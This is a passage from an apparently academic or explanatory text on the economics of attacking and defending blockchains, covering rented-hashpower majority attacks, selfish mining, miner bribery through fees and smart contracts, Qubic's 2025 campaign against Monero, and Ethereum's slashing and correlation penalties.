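Suppose the rental price rises by 20%, the coin falls by 10%, and the attacker needs six blocks. The attacker pays $1.8 million for hashpower and collects rewards worth $1.35 million, so the attack costs $450,000. The stolen coins also lose 10% of their value, so the attacker profits only by stealing coins worth more than $500,000 before the fall. Bitcoin's protection against renters therefore comes largely from the shortage of rentable hashpower, which would make κ very large.

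*"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* (Gans and Halaburda, 2023) shows that the net cost can even be negative. Suppose a miner with 40% of the hashpower moves its machines to a secret branch. The public branch keeps the other 60%, so the miner rents slightly more than another 20% to outpace it. The secret branch then grows by one block about every 17 minutes instead of every ten. If 3,000 transactions arrive every ten minutes and a block holds 2,000, about 5,000 arrive between the miner's blocks, and it can choose the best-paying 2,000 from those instead of from 3,000.

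Suppose this raises the fees in each block from $5,000 to $7,000. A block still costs $250,000 to mine but now brings in $252,000, so the attacker gains $2,000 per block without double-spending. The other miners lose the rewards for every block on the abandoned branch. This attack is harder to notice than a double-spend because no merchant loses a payment.

The attacker rents a third of its hashpower. If that third costs 3% more than the hashpower it owns, the extra $2,500 per block turns the gain into a loss. A small fall in the coin's price has the same effect. In February 2020, fees typically added only 0.5% to 2.5% to the value of the new coins in a Bitcoin block, so even a large percentage rise in fees was worth little.

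Gans and Halaburda's result holds only if the attacker already mines on the chain, blocks are full, the coin price stays stable and other miners join slowly. The public branch also slows down during the attack, so its fees rise and attract newcomers. If equally efficient newcomers restore the public branch to its original strength, the attacker needs more hashpower than the whole chain had before, and the net cost becomes positive.

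For a complete outsider, the net cost is positive from the start, but it can be tiny. The outsider's branch must grow faster than the public one, so it uses up the best-paying transactions and has to fill its one extra block with transactions that pay lower fees. If hashpower and coin prices stay the same, the attack costs less than the fees in a single normal block.

An insider with a majority gains more if it keeps excluding everyone else's blocks until the software lowers the difficulty, as the six colluding miners did in the earlier example. Its blocks then arrive faster, and it collects more new coins as well as fees.

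### Counterattacks

A victim can rent hashpower too. If an exchange loses a payment to a reorganization, it can use rented hashpower to extend the original branch until it is the longest again, which restores the payment. Moroz and colleagues model the contest as a game in which the attacker and victim take turns choosing whether to fight or quit.

Suppose the disputed coins are worth $100,000, each attack has a net cost of $85,000, and each one lowers the value of the coins by $10,000. If the exchange never fights back, the attacker spends $85,000 to gain coins worth $90,000. If the exchange fights back, it spends $85,000 to recover coins that are by then worth $80,000, a loss of $5,000. But suppose giving in would cost it $15,000 in lost reputation, so it fights back. The attacker would then have to spend another $85,000 for coins worth $70,000, so it quits, having lost its first $85,000.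 An attacker who foresees this never starts, so the exchange spends nothing.

The result depends on the victim being the last player who still gains by fighting. Moroz and colleagues show that, when each attack lowers the value of the coins by the same amount ($10,000 here), it is enough for the victim's loss of reputation to exceed that amount. The profit from each further attack must also shrink, either because the coin loses value or because hashpower becomes more expensive. The loss of value is less certain, because prices stayed stable or rose after some real attacks.

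An attacker can weaken the deterrent by robbing several exchanges at once. It then has more at stake than any one of them and may be willing to fight longer. A single counterattack would restore the payments to all the victims, so each would prefer that another pay for it. This is the second-order free-rider problem again, and no rule in the protocol assigns the counterattack to anyone. Budish adds that, for the deterrent to work, every large user of Bitcoin would have to be able and willing to launch a majority attack at a moment's notice.

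Some evidence suggests that counterattacks happen. In February 2020 a monitoring system recorded eight reorganizations of Bitcoin Gold that together reversed about $120,000 of payments. Moroz and colleagues identified what appeared to be three contests, two with one attack and one counterattack each, and a third with four moves. They called the evidence preliminary, and nobody knows who took part. If these were counterattacks, the threat of retaliation had not prevented the first attacks.

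### Selfish mining

A miner with less than half the hashpower can also gain by withholding blocks. Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer described this strategy, selfish mining, in 2013. Suppose Rosa finds a block and keeps it secret while she works on the next one. If she finds a second block before the others find any, she is two blocks ahead. She keeps mining in secret until the public branch is only one block behind hers, then publishes everything. The other miners lose all the blocks they found in the meantime.

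If the others find a block while Rosa has only one hidden, she publishes hers immediately. The two branches are then equally long, and the branch that gets the next block wins. We assume the worst case for Rosa, in which all the other miners build on the rival block.

Let a be Rosa's share of the hashpower, and let a round begin whenever she has nothing hidden. With probability 1 − a, the others find the first block and keep it. With probability a(1 − a), there is a tie, and whoever finds the next block keeps two. With probability a², Rosa gets two blocks ahead and keeps an average of 2 + a/(1 − 2a). The average number of surviving blocks per round is therefore

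- 2a²(2 − a) + a³/(1 − 2a) for Rosa, and
- (1 − a) + 2a(1 − a)² for everyone else.

With a third of the hashpower, Rosa keeps 13/27 of a block per round and the others keep 26/27, so she gets the same third she would have earned honestly. With 40% she gets about 48% of the surviving blocks, but with 30% she gets only 27%. One third is the threshold for profit in the worst case, so Gans and Halaburda describe selfish mining as a strategy for miners with between a third and a half of the hashpower. The threshold falls to a quarter if half of the other miners' hashpower builds on Rosa's block during a tie.

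At first, Rosa earns less than an honest miner would, because she finds blocks no faster than before and loses some of them in ties. She starts to gain when the software lowers the difficulty because fewer blocks are surviving. She must therefore keep up the strategy for days or weeks, during which other miners may notice that unusually many of their blocks are being discarded. Qubic, a project that attracted miners by paying them more than other pools did, reportedly used selfish mining against the currency Monero in 2025.

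Selfish mining takes income from honest miners and may drive some of them out of mining, though it does not reverse old payments as a double-spend does. It would also be hard to punish with an automatic fine, because a block that a miner deliberately published late looks the same as one delayed by a slow connection.

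## Bribing miners with fees, side payments and contracts

Nakamoto expected a miner with most of the hashpower to behave well, because years of honest mining would bring in more than a single fraud. Joseph Bonneau pointed out in 2016 that this reasoning fails when the majority is bribed. An attacker who pays for other people's machines for two hours loses the majority when the payments stop, so has no future mining income to protect. The bribed miners do have future income, but each owns only a small part of what the attack puts at risk. The price of a bribe depends on whether the miner expects to be paid, how the attacker checks the work, and who bears the loss if the attack fails.

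### Direct payments and generous pools

The simplest bribe is to pay the owners of mining machines to work on blocks the attacker chooses. Bonneau reported that online marketplaces for hashpower charged up to about 3% more than the machines could earn by mining. The attacker keeps the rewards for the blocks on its own branch, so in Bonneau's simplest model its net cost is only this premium. If each block earned $250,000, replacing six blocks would cost $45,000.

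This bargain requires the miner and the attacker to trust each other. A miner paid in advance can keep mining the public branch, and an attacker who promised to pay afterwards can disappear. A marketplace can hold the money, but then both must trust the marketplace. If the attack fails, the attacker has still paid for the work and has no block rewards to offset the cost.

An attacker can solve part of the problem by opening a mining pool, a group of miners who share their rewards to get a steadier income. The pool's operator decides which block the members work on. Members send in near misses, guesses that almost meet the target, to show how much work they have done. The attacker can pay, say, 2% more per near miss than honest mining would earn, which an honest pool cannot match without losing money.

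The operator can tell from the near misses that the members are really working. The members have to trust the operator to pay, but they can start with a few machines and leave after the first missed payment. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, notes that such a pool could operate normally until the day of the attack and then send its members work for the secret branch. If the attack fails, the operator bears the loss, because it owes the members for their near misses whichever branch wins.

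Bonneau's low estimate assumes that nobody bids against the attacker. The miners who found the six public blocks would lose $1.5 million in rewards if the attack succeeded, so they should be willing to spend nearly that much on counter-bribes. The attacker would then have to pay at least $1.5 million instead of $45,000.

### Fees that exist only on one branch

An attacker can also offer the bribe as a transaction fee. Liao and Katz (2017) took the idea for *Incentivizing Blockchain Forks via Whale Transactions* from a real Bitcoin transaction that carried a fee of 291 bitcoins, perhaps by mistake. In their "whale attack", the attacker mines a secret branch alone while the merchant waits for six blocks. If the branch is still behind when the merchant hands over the goods, the attacker publishes it and issues transactions with very large fees that miners can collect only on that branch.

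This requires no trust, because miners can see the fee before they start and the ledger's rules pay it to whoever adds the block. But if the branch loses, the bribed miners lose both the fee and the ordinary block reward, so they need a large fee to make the risk worthwhile.

Suppose the attacker and Mia each have 20% of the hashpower, and the attacker's branch is six blocks behind. If Mia stays on the public branch, the attack will almost certainly fail and she will earn a quarter of the rewards, since that branch has 80% of the hashpower. If she joins the attacker, they have 40% against 60%, and by Nakamoto's formula their chance of getting ahead is (2/3)^7, or about 5.9%. She would then earn half of the rewards on the winning branch. Joining therefore cuts her expected share from 25% to about 2.9%, so each block on the attacker's branch must pay about 8.5 times the normal reward before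 she switches.

Liao and Katz calculate that a miner with 10% of the hashpower would need an extra 140 block rewards per block in the same position, and one with 5% would need 682. A smaller miner needs a larger bribe because joining does less to help the attacker's branch win. The bribes shrink quickly as the attacker's branch catches up: when it is only one block behind, the miner with 5% needs an extra 1.64 rewards and Mia needs almost nothing.

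They then simulated the attack on Bitcoin's mining pools as they were in summer 2016, with an attacker who controlled 18.8% of the hashpower. Starting six blocks behind, the attacker's cheapest plan was to bribe the four next-largest pools, which cost 768 block rewards on average, or 9,600 bitcoins at the time. Bribing only two pools gave the attacker a majority of 53.2% but cost far more. The race lasts a long time when the majority is that small, so the public branch often pulls further ahead, and the necessary fee rises steeply with each block of its lead.

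These figures are probably too high, because each simulated miner considers only its own hashpower and the attacker's. A miner who expected other pools to accept the bribe would accept a smaller one. But the model also leaves out any fall in the coin's value, which would push the figures the other way.

### Contracts that pay on proof

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds coins and releases them when specified conditions are met. An attacker can use one to bribe miners without either side having to trust the other, because the attacker deposits the money in advance and the miners can read the conditions. In 2018 Patrick McCorry, Alexander Hicks and Sarah Meiklejohn designed three such contracts, which they summarize in *Smart Contracts and Bribes* on the research blog Bentham's Gaze.

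The first of these, CensorshipCon, targeted Ethereum when it still used mining. Ethereum then paid a partial reward for "uncles", valid blocks left out of the chain in favor of a competing block, if a later block referred to them. The attacker pays miners to produce only uncles, while its own blocks form the chain and decide which payments go through. Most of the bribed miners' income comes from the protocol, so the attacker pays only a top-up and may profit. The attacker needs more hashpower than the remaining honest miners. If about half of all miners accept the bribe, as little as 25% of the total can be enough.

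HistoryRevisionCon pays miners to replace part of the chain's history. The first bribed miner's block on the new branch must include the transaction that creates the contract. The contract checks that this block is at the right height and that other contracts on the branch are in the state the attacker wants, then sends the bribe to the block's miner. Later miners on the branch claim their payments in the same way. The attacker and the miners need to trust only the contract. But the contract exists only on the new branch, so if that branch loses, the miners receive nothing, as in the whale attack.

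GoldfingerCon is a contract meant to destroy Bitcoin by paying miners in ether to produce empty blocks. Each block's header contains a fingerprint of all the block's transactions. If that fingerprint matches the transaction that pays the miner, the block contains no other transactions. In 2018, this check cost about $0.50 per block. Miners are paid for each empty block, even if the attack fails.

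A miner who produces an empty Bitcoin block still receives the new coins and gives up only the fees. If fees add 2% to a $250,000 reward, the bribe must exceed $5,000 per block, or $720,000 for a full day of empty blocks. This estimate leaves out the miner's loss if Bitcoin's price falls, but the bribe keeps its value because it is paid in a different currency.

The founder of the mining pool BTC.TOP made such a threat before the contracts appeared, announcing that he had $100 million ready to kill any small offshoot of Bitcoin that his opponents created. Bitcoin's supporters often reply that they could change the hash function and make the attackers' machines worthless. Bentham's Gaze points out that this wouldn't deter attackers if another valuable currency used the same function, because they could mine that currency instead. A new function might also let people mine Bitcoin with graphics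 cards, which are easier to rent than specialized chips.

Contracts can also pay members of a mining pool to act against it. Velner, Teutsch and Luu (2017), in *Smart Contracts Make Bitcoin Mining Pools Vulnerable*, argue that if members are rational, an attacker with a single mining chip could in theory use such payments to destroy every large pool at no loss. Conditional payments can serve ordinary purposes too. Bell (2017), in *Trustless Segwit activation bounty protocol (aka. bribing the miners)*, proposed a fund that would pay Bitcoin miners if an upgrade called Segwit took effect and would otherwise refund its contributors.

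### Insuring the bribed miners

The whale attack is expensive because miners who join it earn nothing if it fails. *Pay To Win* (Judmayer, Stifter and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack without that risk, in which the attacker uses a contract on Ethereum to bribe Bitcoin miners.

After the merchant has waited six blocks and released the goods, the attacker submits templates for seven replacement blocks to the contract. The templates repeat the transactions on the public branch, except that the coins paid to the merchant go back to the attacker. Miners may change only the parts needed to find a proof of work and to record an Ethereum address for payment. The contract checks the proof and confirms that the rest of the template is unchanged. The attacker then publishes the finished block on Bitcoin, and the block reward goes to the attacker's address.

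The contract pays miners in ether whichever branch wins. Suppose a block earns 8.25 bitcoins in new coins and fees, and the bribe is one bitcoin per block. For each block, a bribed miner receives the equivalent of 9.25 bitcoins if the attack succeeds and 8.25 if it fails, which is what the block would have earned on the winning branch. The contract also repays the miners whose six public blocks were displaced, which removes their reason to offer counter-bribes.

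If every miner accepts, the attacker spends 49.5 bitcoins on the displaced miners, 7 on bribes and about 0.5 on running the contract, for a total of 57. It also pays the ordinary rewards for the seven new blocks, but recovers that money by collecting the same rewards on Bitcoin. If the attack fails completely, the attacker loses 58.25 bitcoins, because it pays for seven blocks and collects nothing. It must deposit 114.75 bitcoins' worth of ether in advance so that miners can see the money is there.

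If only two thirds of the hashpower accepts the bribe, the race lasts longer and the expected cost rises to 71 bitcoins. Judmayer and colleagues compare this with about 1,000 for the whale attack at the same share. They appear to have read Liao and Katz's figures as bitcoins, but the unit in that model is a whole block reward, so the real difference is larger. Guaranteeing payment makes the attack cheaper because miners no longer need compensation for a risk they mostly cannot control.

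Several attackers can share one contract. A thief who double-spends 6 bitcoins would lose money by spending 57 on the attack, but twelve such thieves could split that cost and reverse all their payments in one reorganization for 4.75 bitcoins each. Victims would have trouble noticing the offer, because it could be posted on any blockchain whose contracts can check Bitcoin's proof of work. They could still offer a counter-bribe, but would first have to find out what the attackers were paying.

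These costs are based on constant exchange rates and rational miners who care only about short-term profit. A miner who expected the attack to reduce the value of its machines would want more than one bitcoin. When Judmayer and colleagues wrote, Ethereum contracts also could not check every currency's proof of work at a reasonable cost. Litecoin's was too expensive to check, but its developers cannot control what contracts on other chains may be able to do later. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, study similar contracts for bribing Ethereum's validators.

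### A bribe that costs nothing

The attacker can save even more by promising to pay only if the attack fails. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) credits this idea to Andrew Miller. P is the normal reward and epsilon is a small extra amount.

Buterin's example uses the Bitcoin reward of the time, 25 bitcoins per block. Branch A is the public one, and branch B reverses the attacker's payments. A block earns the reward only if its branch wins. The attacker promises 25.01 bitcoins for every block mined on B if B loses.

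| Miner's choice | If A wins | If B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Mine on A | 25 | 0 |
| Mine on B, no bribe | 0 | 25 |
| Mine on B, with the promise | 25.01 | 25 |

With the promise, mining on B pays 0.01 more than mining on A if A wins and 25 more if B wins. Mining on B is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better choice whatever a miner expects the others to do, even if the miner expects the attack to fail. If all miners reason this way, B wins and the attacker owes nothing.

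The attacker needs enough money to make the promise believable, which is about 175 bitcoins for seven blocks. The attacker gets this money back if the attack succeeds. Buterin concludes that proof of work has almost no security margin against such an attack, because the sum depends on the block reward and the length of the branch, not on the cost of the mining machines.

The attack is weaker if miners doubt that the attacker will pay, but it can still work. Suppose a miner thinks there is a 90% chance that the attacker would pay. The promise is then worth about 22.5 bitcoins if A wins, less than the 25 from mining on A, so she will join B only if she thinks it has at least a 9% chance of winning. The attacker can make up for this doubt by promising 28 bitcoins instead of 25.01, since 90% of 28 is 25.2. The larger promise costs the attacker nothing extra if B wins. A contract that holds the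 deposit would remove most of the doubt.

The table also assumes that no single miner decides which branch wins. Suppose instead that two of three equal miners are on A and one is on B. A wins, so the miners on A earn 25 each and the miner on B earns 25.01. If one of the miners on A switches to B, B wins and she still earns 25, so she has no reason to switch. A narrow victory for A can therefore be stable, and the attacker has to pay.

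Buterin considered whether miners could deliberately arrange for 51% to stay on A while 49% mined on B to collect the bribe, the split that would earn them the most as a group. But every miner would rather be among the 49%. With thousands of miners, hardly any expect their own move to change the result, so they keep switching to B until it wins. Buterin thought a more complex scheme might one day keep miners coordinated, but he knew of none that did.

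A counter-promise is more effective. Suppose the victims offer 25.02 bitcoins for every block on A if A loses. Miners now earn more on B if A wins and more on A if B wins, so neither choice is dominant and miners want to be on the losing side. Whichever side loses the race has to pay, so the attacker can no longer count on winning for free. But if the attacker has robbed many merchants at once, paying for the counter-promise raises the same free-rider problem as paying for a counterattack.

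Buterin suggests that proof of work may survive because enough miners are altruistic that attackers can't be sure of success. He also proposes security deposits, which miners would lose for supporting two branches. An attacker would then have to promise more than the deposit and the reward combined.

### Why small miners are cheaper to corrupt

A successful attack may reduce the price of the coin, and with it every miner's future income. Budish estimated the cost of compensating miners for this loss in full. Newman shows that an attacker can pay far less. A miner, like a validator whose vote is unlikely to be decisive, has little effect on whether the attack succeeds, so she needs compensation only for the extra risk of loss that her own participation creates.

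Newman argues that a miner's chance of deciding the outcome of an attack should be roughly in proportion to its size. If so, dividing mining among ten times as many equal miners cuts the total cost of bribing them to a tenth. Suppose a successful attack would destroy $1 billion of future mining income. With ten equal miners, each stands to lose $100 million. If each one raises the chance of success by ten percentage points by joining, it expects to lose $10 million by taking part, and bribing all ten costs $100 million. With a hundred equal miners, each stands to lose $10 million and raises the chance of success by one percentage point. A bribe of $100,000 is then enough for each, and bribing all hundred costs $10 million.

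Bribing more people takes more organization, but a public pool or a contract can make the same offer to everyone at once. This directly challenges the premise that there are too many enforcers to bribe. If miners are convinced that the attack will succeed whatever they do, the bribe needs to cover only the income they lose during the attack.

Newman applies the argument to an attack that reverses 150 Bitcoin blocks, about a day of transactions. He assumes that miners with 40% of the hashpower refuse to take part and that none of the others has more than 5%. The attacker replaces the reward for every block on its branch and adds a bribe that is largest when the race is close, since a single block matters most then. The attack is almost certain to succeed and costs about 12,200 bitcoins on average, or $310 million at the time. Full compensation under Budish's method would cost about 1 million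 bitcoins if the attack destroyed three years of income, as Newman assumes here, or over 1.2 million if it destroyed nearly four.

The attack is cheap on average, but in the worst case, when the race stays close for a long time, the attacker would owe about 2.35 million bitcoins, or $60 billion. Miners must believe that the attacker would pay even then, or the bribes will not persuade them when the outcome is in doubt, so the attacker needs enormous credit. Newman suggests that the attacker might buy insurance, but it is hard to imagine an insurer able and willing to cover $60 billion for a fraud.

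A successful attacker could recover the cost by betting on a fall in the price. For example, it could borrow 20,000 bitcoins and sell them at $25,000 each, for $500 million. It could then buy another 20,000 and resell them at about the same price. The attack would reverse this last sale, so the attacker would have 20,000 coins to return to the lender and would keep the $500 million. The buyers must have paid in a form that cannot be recalled within a day. A counterattack like those that Moroz and colleagues modelled might restore the buyers' coins but would not restore the price, so it would deter the attacker less.

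Newman's result appears to contradict Liao and Katz, who found large miners cheaper to bribe, but the two models make different assumptions. In Liao and Katz's whale attack, a miner is paid only if the attacker's branch wins, and a large miner improves the branch's chances by joining. Their model also leaves out the future income that miners would lose if the attack succeeded. Newman's attacker pays for each block as it arrives, so miners keep their payment even if the attack fails, but they lose future income if it succeeds. A large miner has more income to lose and more influence over whether the attack succeeds, so it is more expensive to bribe.

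Large mining pools are not necessarily safe under Newman's assumptions either. An operator that keeps 1% of a pool's profits bears only about 1% of the pool's future losses, so it may accept a bribe that an owner of the same hashpower would refuse.

Newman discusses several things that could stop the attack:

- **Agreements among miners.** They could promise to defend the public branch until a certain number have defected. But miners have trouble making such promises credible, and the attacker can offer more until that number is reached.
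- **Counter-bribes.** Victims and large miners have the most reason to pay, but users would then have to watch constantly for attacks and pay miners for protection.
- **Private penalties.** Newman considers Ethereum much less exposed than Bitcoin because of slashing.
- **The law.** Organizing the attack would probably count as market manipulation in the United States. This deters people whom the authorities can identify and reach.
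- **Fewer ways to profit.** If nobody could bet heavily against a currency or cash out before its price fell, the attack would lose much of its appeal.

Newman has little trust in miners' goodwill. When the mining pool F2Pool manipulated its block timestamps for profit, its members did not leave in large numbers.

### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In 2025 Qubic, a blockchain project led by Sergey Ivancheglo, tested how far higher pay could draw Monero miners away from their usual pools and into its own. Monero is a currency designed for private payments, and people mine it with ordinary computer processors. Qubic rewarded miners with its own token, QUBIC. It sold the Monero they mined and used the proceeds to buy and destroy QUBIC tokens to support their price. The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* (2025) reported that Qubic's share of Monero's hashpower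 rose from under 2% in mid-May to over 27% by late July, when it was briefly the largest pool.

This closely resembled Bonneau's generous pool, except that Qubic announced its intentions. Ivancheglo said that it would try to take 51% of the hashpower in August and might reject other pools' blocks. He called the plan a demonstration and denied any wish to do harm. Dan Dadybayo, a researcher at the software company Unstoppable Wallet, estimated that Monero paid its miners about $130,000 a day and that an attacker could buy a majority for $7,000 to $10,000 a day. That is 5% to 8% of the miners' income, in line with Bonneau's argument that a briber pays only the amount above what miners would otherwise earn. Monero's miners also had less to lose than Bitcoin's if their currency collapsed, because their processors would still be useful for other work.

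In August Qubic announced that it had achieved a 51% takeover of Monero. Lee and Kim (2025) tested this claim in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*. Monero blocks do not name their miners, but Qubic's blocks contained a distinctive pattern in a field that pools can fill as they like. Lee and Kim checked this pattern against keys that Qubic published each week. They also collected blocks that were left out of the main chain and sampled the pool's instructions to its miners every five seconds.

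Qubic's share over the whole period was 22%. It approached or briefly exceeded half in a few six-hour windows, but never over a full day or week. Lee and Kim then looked for periods with unusually many discarded blocks, a sign of selfish mining, and found ten. Qubic's share in these periods ranged from 23% to 34% and averaged 28%.

News reports also described a six-block reorganization, which does not prove the claim of a majority because a selfish miner can replace six blocks without one. On Monero, where a block arrives every two minutes, a pool with 28% of the hashpower that continuously followed the strategy described by Eyal and Sirer would do so about once a day. Lee and Kim did find that longer reorganizations became more frequent during the campaign, which made recent payments less reliable.

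Qubic's selfish mining in Monero earned it 25.3% of the rewards across the ten intervals, less than the 28% it would have earned by mining honestly with its 28% share. It beat honest mining in only two of the intervals, by small margins. The standard model of selfish mining predicts 25.5%, and a more cautious version, in which the pool publishes its hidden blocks earlier, predicts 17.8%. These figures exclude whatever Qubic gained from publicity or from a higher price for its token. Lee and Kim also show that a pool whose average share is too low for selfish mining to be profitable could still profit by mining selfishly only during periods when its share is temporarily high.

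Monero's users resisted Qubic without payment from the protocol. According to community accounts that Lee and Kim treat as anecdotal, volunteers monitored Qubic's internal network, reconstructed its hidden blocks and tried to publish them before Qubic did. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages, and the volunteers broke the first scheme. Qubic later left some transactions out of the instructions it sent to miners, so outsiders could no longer reconstruct a block in time. Developers also discussed changing the fork-choice rule to penalize blocks that arrive late, but such a rule needs reliable limits on how long honest messages take to arrive.

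## Slashing and accountable safety

A miner who helped Qubic withhold Monero blocks risked losing some income but not the processor. Under proof of stake, the protocol can fine validators by taking capital they have staked, and it needs fines more than mining does. A mining machine can work on only one branch at a time, but a validator can sign votes for two branches with almost no extra computation and collect the reward whichever one wins. Developers call this the nothing-at-stake problem. Slashing addresses it by making certain pairs of signatures an offence.

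### Double voting and surround voting

In Casper, the finality mechanism by Buterin and Griffith, each vote names a source checkpoint that is already justified and a later target checkpoint on the same branch. Matching votes from two thirds of the stake form a link, which justifies the target. Every checkpoint has a height, counted from the start of the ledger.

*Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* bans two kinds of voting. Double voting means signing two different votes whose targets have the same height. Surround voting means signing two votes where one spans the other, such as a vote from height 9 to 12 and another from height 10 to 11.

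Changing branches is not an offence in itself. A validator may vote from 9 to 10 on one branch and, if that branch loses support, from 9 to 11 on another. The proof must therefore show that the voters shared by two conflicting checkpoints broke one of the two rules, not just that the checkpoints had voters in common.

Suppose validators finalize checkpoint A at height 10, which requires a link from A to A′, the next checkpoint on its branch, at height 11. Suppose they also finalize checkpoint B, at height 10 or above, on a branch that does not contain A. A chain of links leads from the start of the ledger to B, and it either includes a checkpoint at height 10 or 11, or skips both heights.

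- If it includes one, that checkpoint is neither A nor A′, so two links have different targets at the same height. Each link has two thirds of the stake behind it, so validators holding at least one third signed both. They have double voted.
- If it skips both heights, it contains a link such as 9 to 12. Validators holding at least one third signed that link as well as the one from 10 to 11. They have surround voted.

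Finalizing both A and B therefore always leaves proof that validators with at least a third of the stake broke a rule. Buterin and Griffith call this guarantee accountable safety. It holds however slow the network is and however many validators are dishonest. Two signatures are enough to prove that a validator broke a rule, without any knowledge of the rest of the ledger. As long as the chain keeps producing blocks, validators with two thirds of the stake can always finalize a new checkpoint without breaking either rule.

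### One offence on Ethereum

Ethereum enforces both rules and also slashes a proposer who signs two blocks for the same slot. According to Upgrading Ethereum's *Annotated Specification*, two votes with the same target epoch count as double voting if they differ in any respect, including which recent block they support.

Suppose Tomas runs one of 500,000 validators, each with a stake of 32 ether. He wants to avoid downtime, so he starts a backup machine with the same signing key while the first is still running. The two machines sign different votes for the same epoch.

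Anyone who notices that a validator has signed two conflicting votes can put both into a report. A proposer includes the report in a block, every node checks the signatures, and the validator's punishment begins. Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification of an upgrade that revised the penalties, allows only one report about votes per block, but that report can cover many validators who signed the same conflicting pair.

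The proposer who includes the report receives 1/4096 of the offender's stake, or about 0.0078 ether ($21 at $2,700 per ether). The code can also split the reward between the proposer and whoever found the evidence, but Ethereum does not use this option. A proposer could copy the finder's report and claim the whole reward, as Benjamin Edgington explains in the "Slashing" chapter of his book *Upgrading Ethereum*. Searching for offences can take a lot of computing, and Edgington writes that it has so far depended on altruists.

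The need for someone to report the offence is a small exception to the premise that code punishes without a volunteer. One volunteer is enough, and the work is sometimes paid. An operator with 1% of the validators proposes about 72 blocks a day, so it can save a report for its own next block and collect the reward. The total reward also grows with the number of offenders. If a third of 500,000 validators double voted, the proposers who reported them would share about 1,300 ether. The harder problem is that a coalition with over a third of the stake can keep the evidence off the chain, as *Bitcoin Staking* (2024) points out.

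Tomas immediately loses 1/4096 of his stake, and the proposer gains the same amount. Before Electra, he would have lost 1/32, or one ether, and the proposer would have received 1/512. Electra also let a single validator hold up to 2,048 ether, for which the old initial penalty would have been 64 ether.

His validator then joins the exit queue, and his remaining stake stays locked for 8,192 epochs, about 36 days. During that time the protocol charges him as if he were absent, even if his machine keeps voting. Edgington puts this charge at up to about 0.08 ether with 500,000 validators, which is ten times the present initial penalty.

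### The correlation penalty

The largest possible fine comes 18 days after the slashing and depends on how many other validators committed offences at around the same time. Let B be the offender's stake, T the total stake, and S all the stake belonging to validators slashed in the 18 days before and after. The correlation penalty is

min(B, 3SB/T).

Finalizing two conflicting checkpoints requires holders of at least a third of the stake to commit slashable offences. At that level 3S/T reaches 1 and the offenders lose their entire stake. Isolated mistakes cost almost nothing. The table gives the combined initial and correlation penalties for a validator with 32 ether. It leaves out the charge for absence and any change in the total stake over the 18 days.

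| Validators slashed, out of 500,000 | Loss now | Loss before Electra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 ether | 1 ether |
| 5,000 | 0.97 ether | 1 ether |
| 50,000 | 9.6 ether | 10 ether |
| One third | 32 ether | 32 ether |

Before Ethereum's Electra upgrade, the code rounded the correlation penalty down to a whole number of ether, so offenders paid none of it until about 1% of the stake had been slashed. Electra removed the rounding and cut the initial penalty. A lone offence now costs much less, while the punishment for a large attack is unchanged.

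The formula counts offences that occur around the same time, regardless of intent. Tens of thousands of operators whose shared software failed on the same day would pay as much as conspirators. The fine is also uncertain for anyone deciding whether to join an attack, because it depends on how many others take part.

These rules still apply on the main network. Its latest upgrade, Fusaka, took place in December 2025, according to The Block, and Ethereum's *Fulu*, the specification for the part of Fusaka that governs validators, lists no change to slashing penalties. The next upgrade may change what happens after a mass slashing. D'Amato and Busa (2025) note in *EIP-8045* that the protocol can still choose slashed validators as proposers, although nodes reject their blocks. If a third of validators had been slashed, about a third of slots would stay empty at first. Ethereum's *Gloas*, a draft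 specification for the next upgrade, excludes slashed validators from proposing.

### The drain on absent validators

A validator that does not vote leaves no signed message that could prove misconduct, so Ethereum penalizes missed votes without determining who is at fault. The penalties for occasional missed votes are small, but those under the inactivity leak, which begins when finality stops, are much larger.

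Suppose validators holding 40 of 100 units of stake go offline. The inactivity leak reduces their stake to 30 units, at which point the active validators' 60 units are two thirds of the total and finality can resume. The offline validators lose a quarter of their stake, whether they went offline deliberately or because of a power cut.

The leak also weakens accountable safety, because the proof assumes that stakes stay fixed. Suppose a long network failure divides honest validators into two equal halves. Each half sees the other as absent and continues on its own branch. Once the leak has halved the absent validators' stake on each branch, the validators present hold two thirds of the remaining stake there, and both branches finalize. No validator has double voted or surround voted, so none can be slashed. Each half has lost half its stake, but only on the branch it did not support.

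Buterin and Griffith recommend that each validator keep whichever finalized checkpoint it saw first. The two halves of the network will end up on different branches even though every validator follows this rule.

### Offences that leave no proof

Slashing depends on contradictory signatures, which censorship does not produce. Suppose Dana sends a payment three seconds before a proposer publishes a block, and the block does not contain it. The proposer may have dropped the payment for a bribe, or the payment may have arrived too late, but the proposer signs the same block in either case. Dana's friends can testify that they forwarded the payment in time, but they may be lying, and even a true statement about when they sent it does not prove when it arrived. A rule that slashed proposers for such omissions would sometimes punish honest ones.

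Ethereum penalizes validators for missing votes without establishing fault. Doing the same for omitted payments is harder. The ledger shows which votes are missing, but an ordinary block does not record which payments were available when the proposer made it.

Harmful transaction ordering leaves even less evidence for slashing. A builder that sees a customer's large purchase and puts its own purchase first has produced a valid block. The validity rules accept both orders, so no signature can prove a violation.

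Budish and colleagues analyze punishment only for attacks that produce conflicting histories, partly because only these can be blamed on an attacker with certainty. They also consider such attacks more serious, comparing them to money disappearing from a bank account, while they compare a chain that stops processing transactions to a bank whose computers are down for a few hours. The second comparison fits a short outage but is less convincing for a cartel that freezes one person's coins for a year.

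### Punishing only the guilty

Proving an offence does not by itself punish the attacker. Budish and colleagues ask when a protocol can punish attackers without harming everyone else. On Bitcoin, a price collapse or a change of hash function would hurt honest miners as much as the attacker. Budish and colleagues call an attack with these consequences "expensive due to collapse". They call an attack "cheap" if the attacker's machines or coins keep their full value.

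Their standard for a better protocol is that it be expensive to attack in the absence of collapse, or EAAC. Holding the market prices of machines and coins fixed, a protocol has this property if it meets two conditions:

- Honest participants can always recover the full value of what they have invested.
- After any attack that makes honest participants accept conflicting histories, there is a later time at which the attackers can recover less than they have invested.

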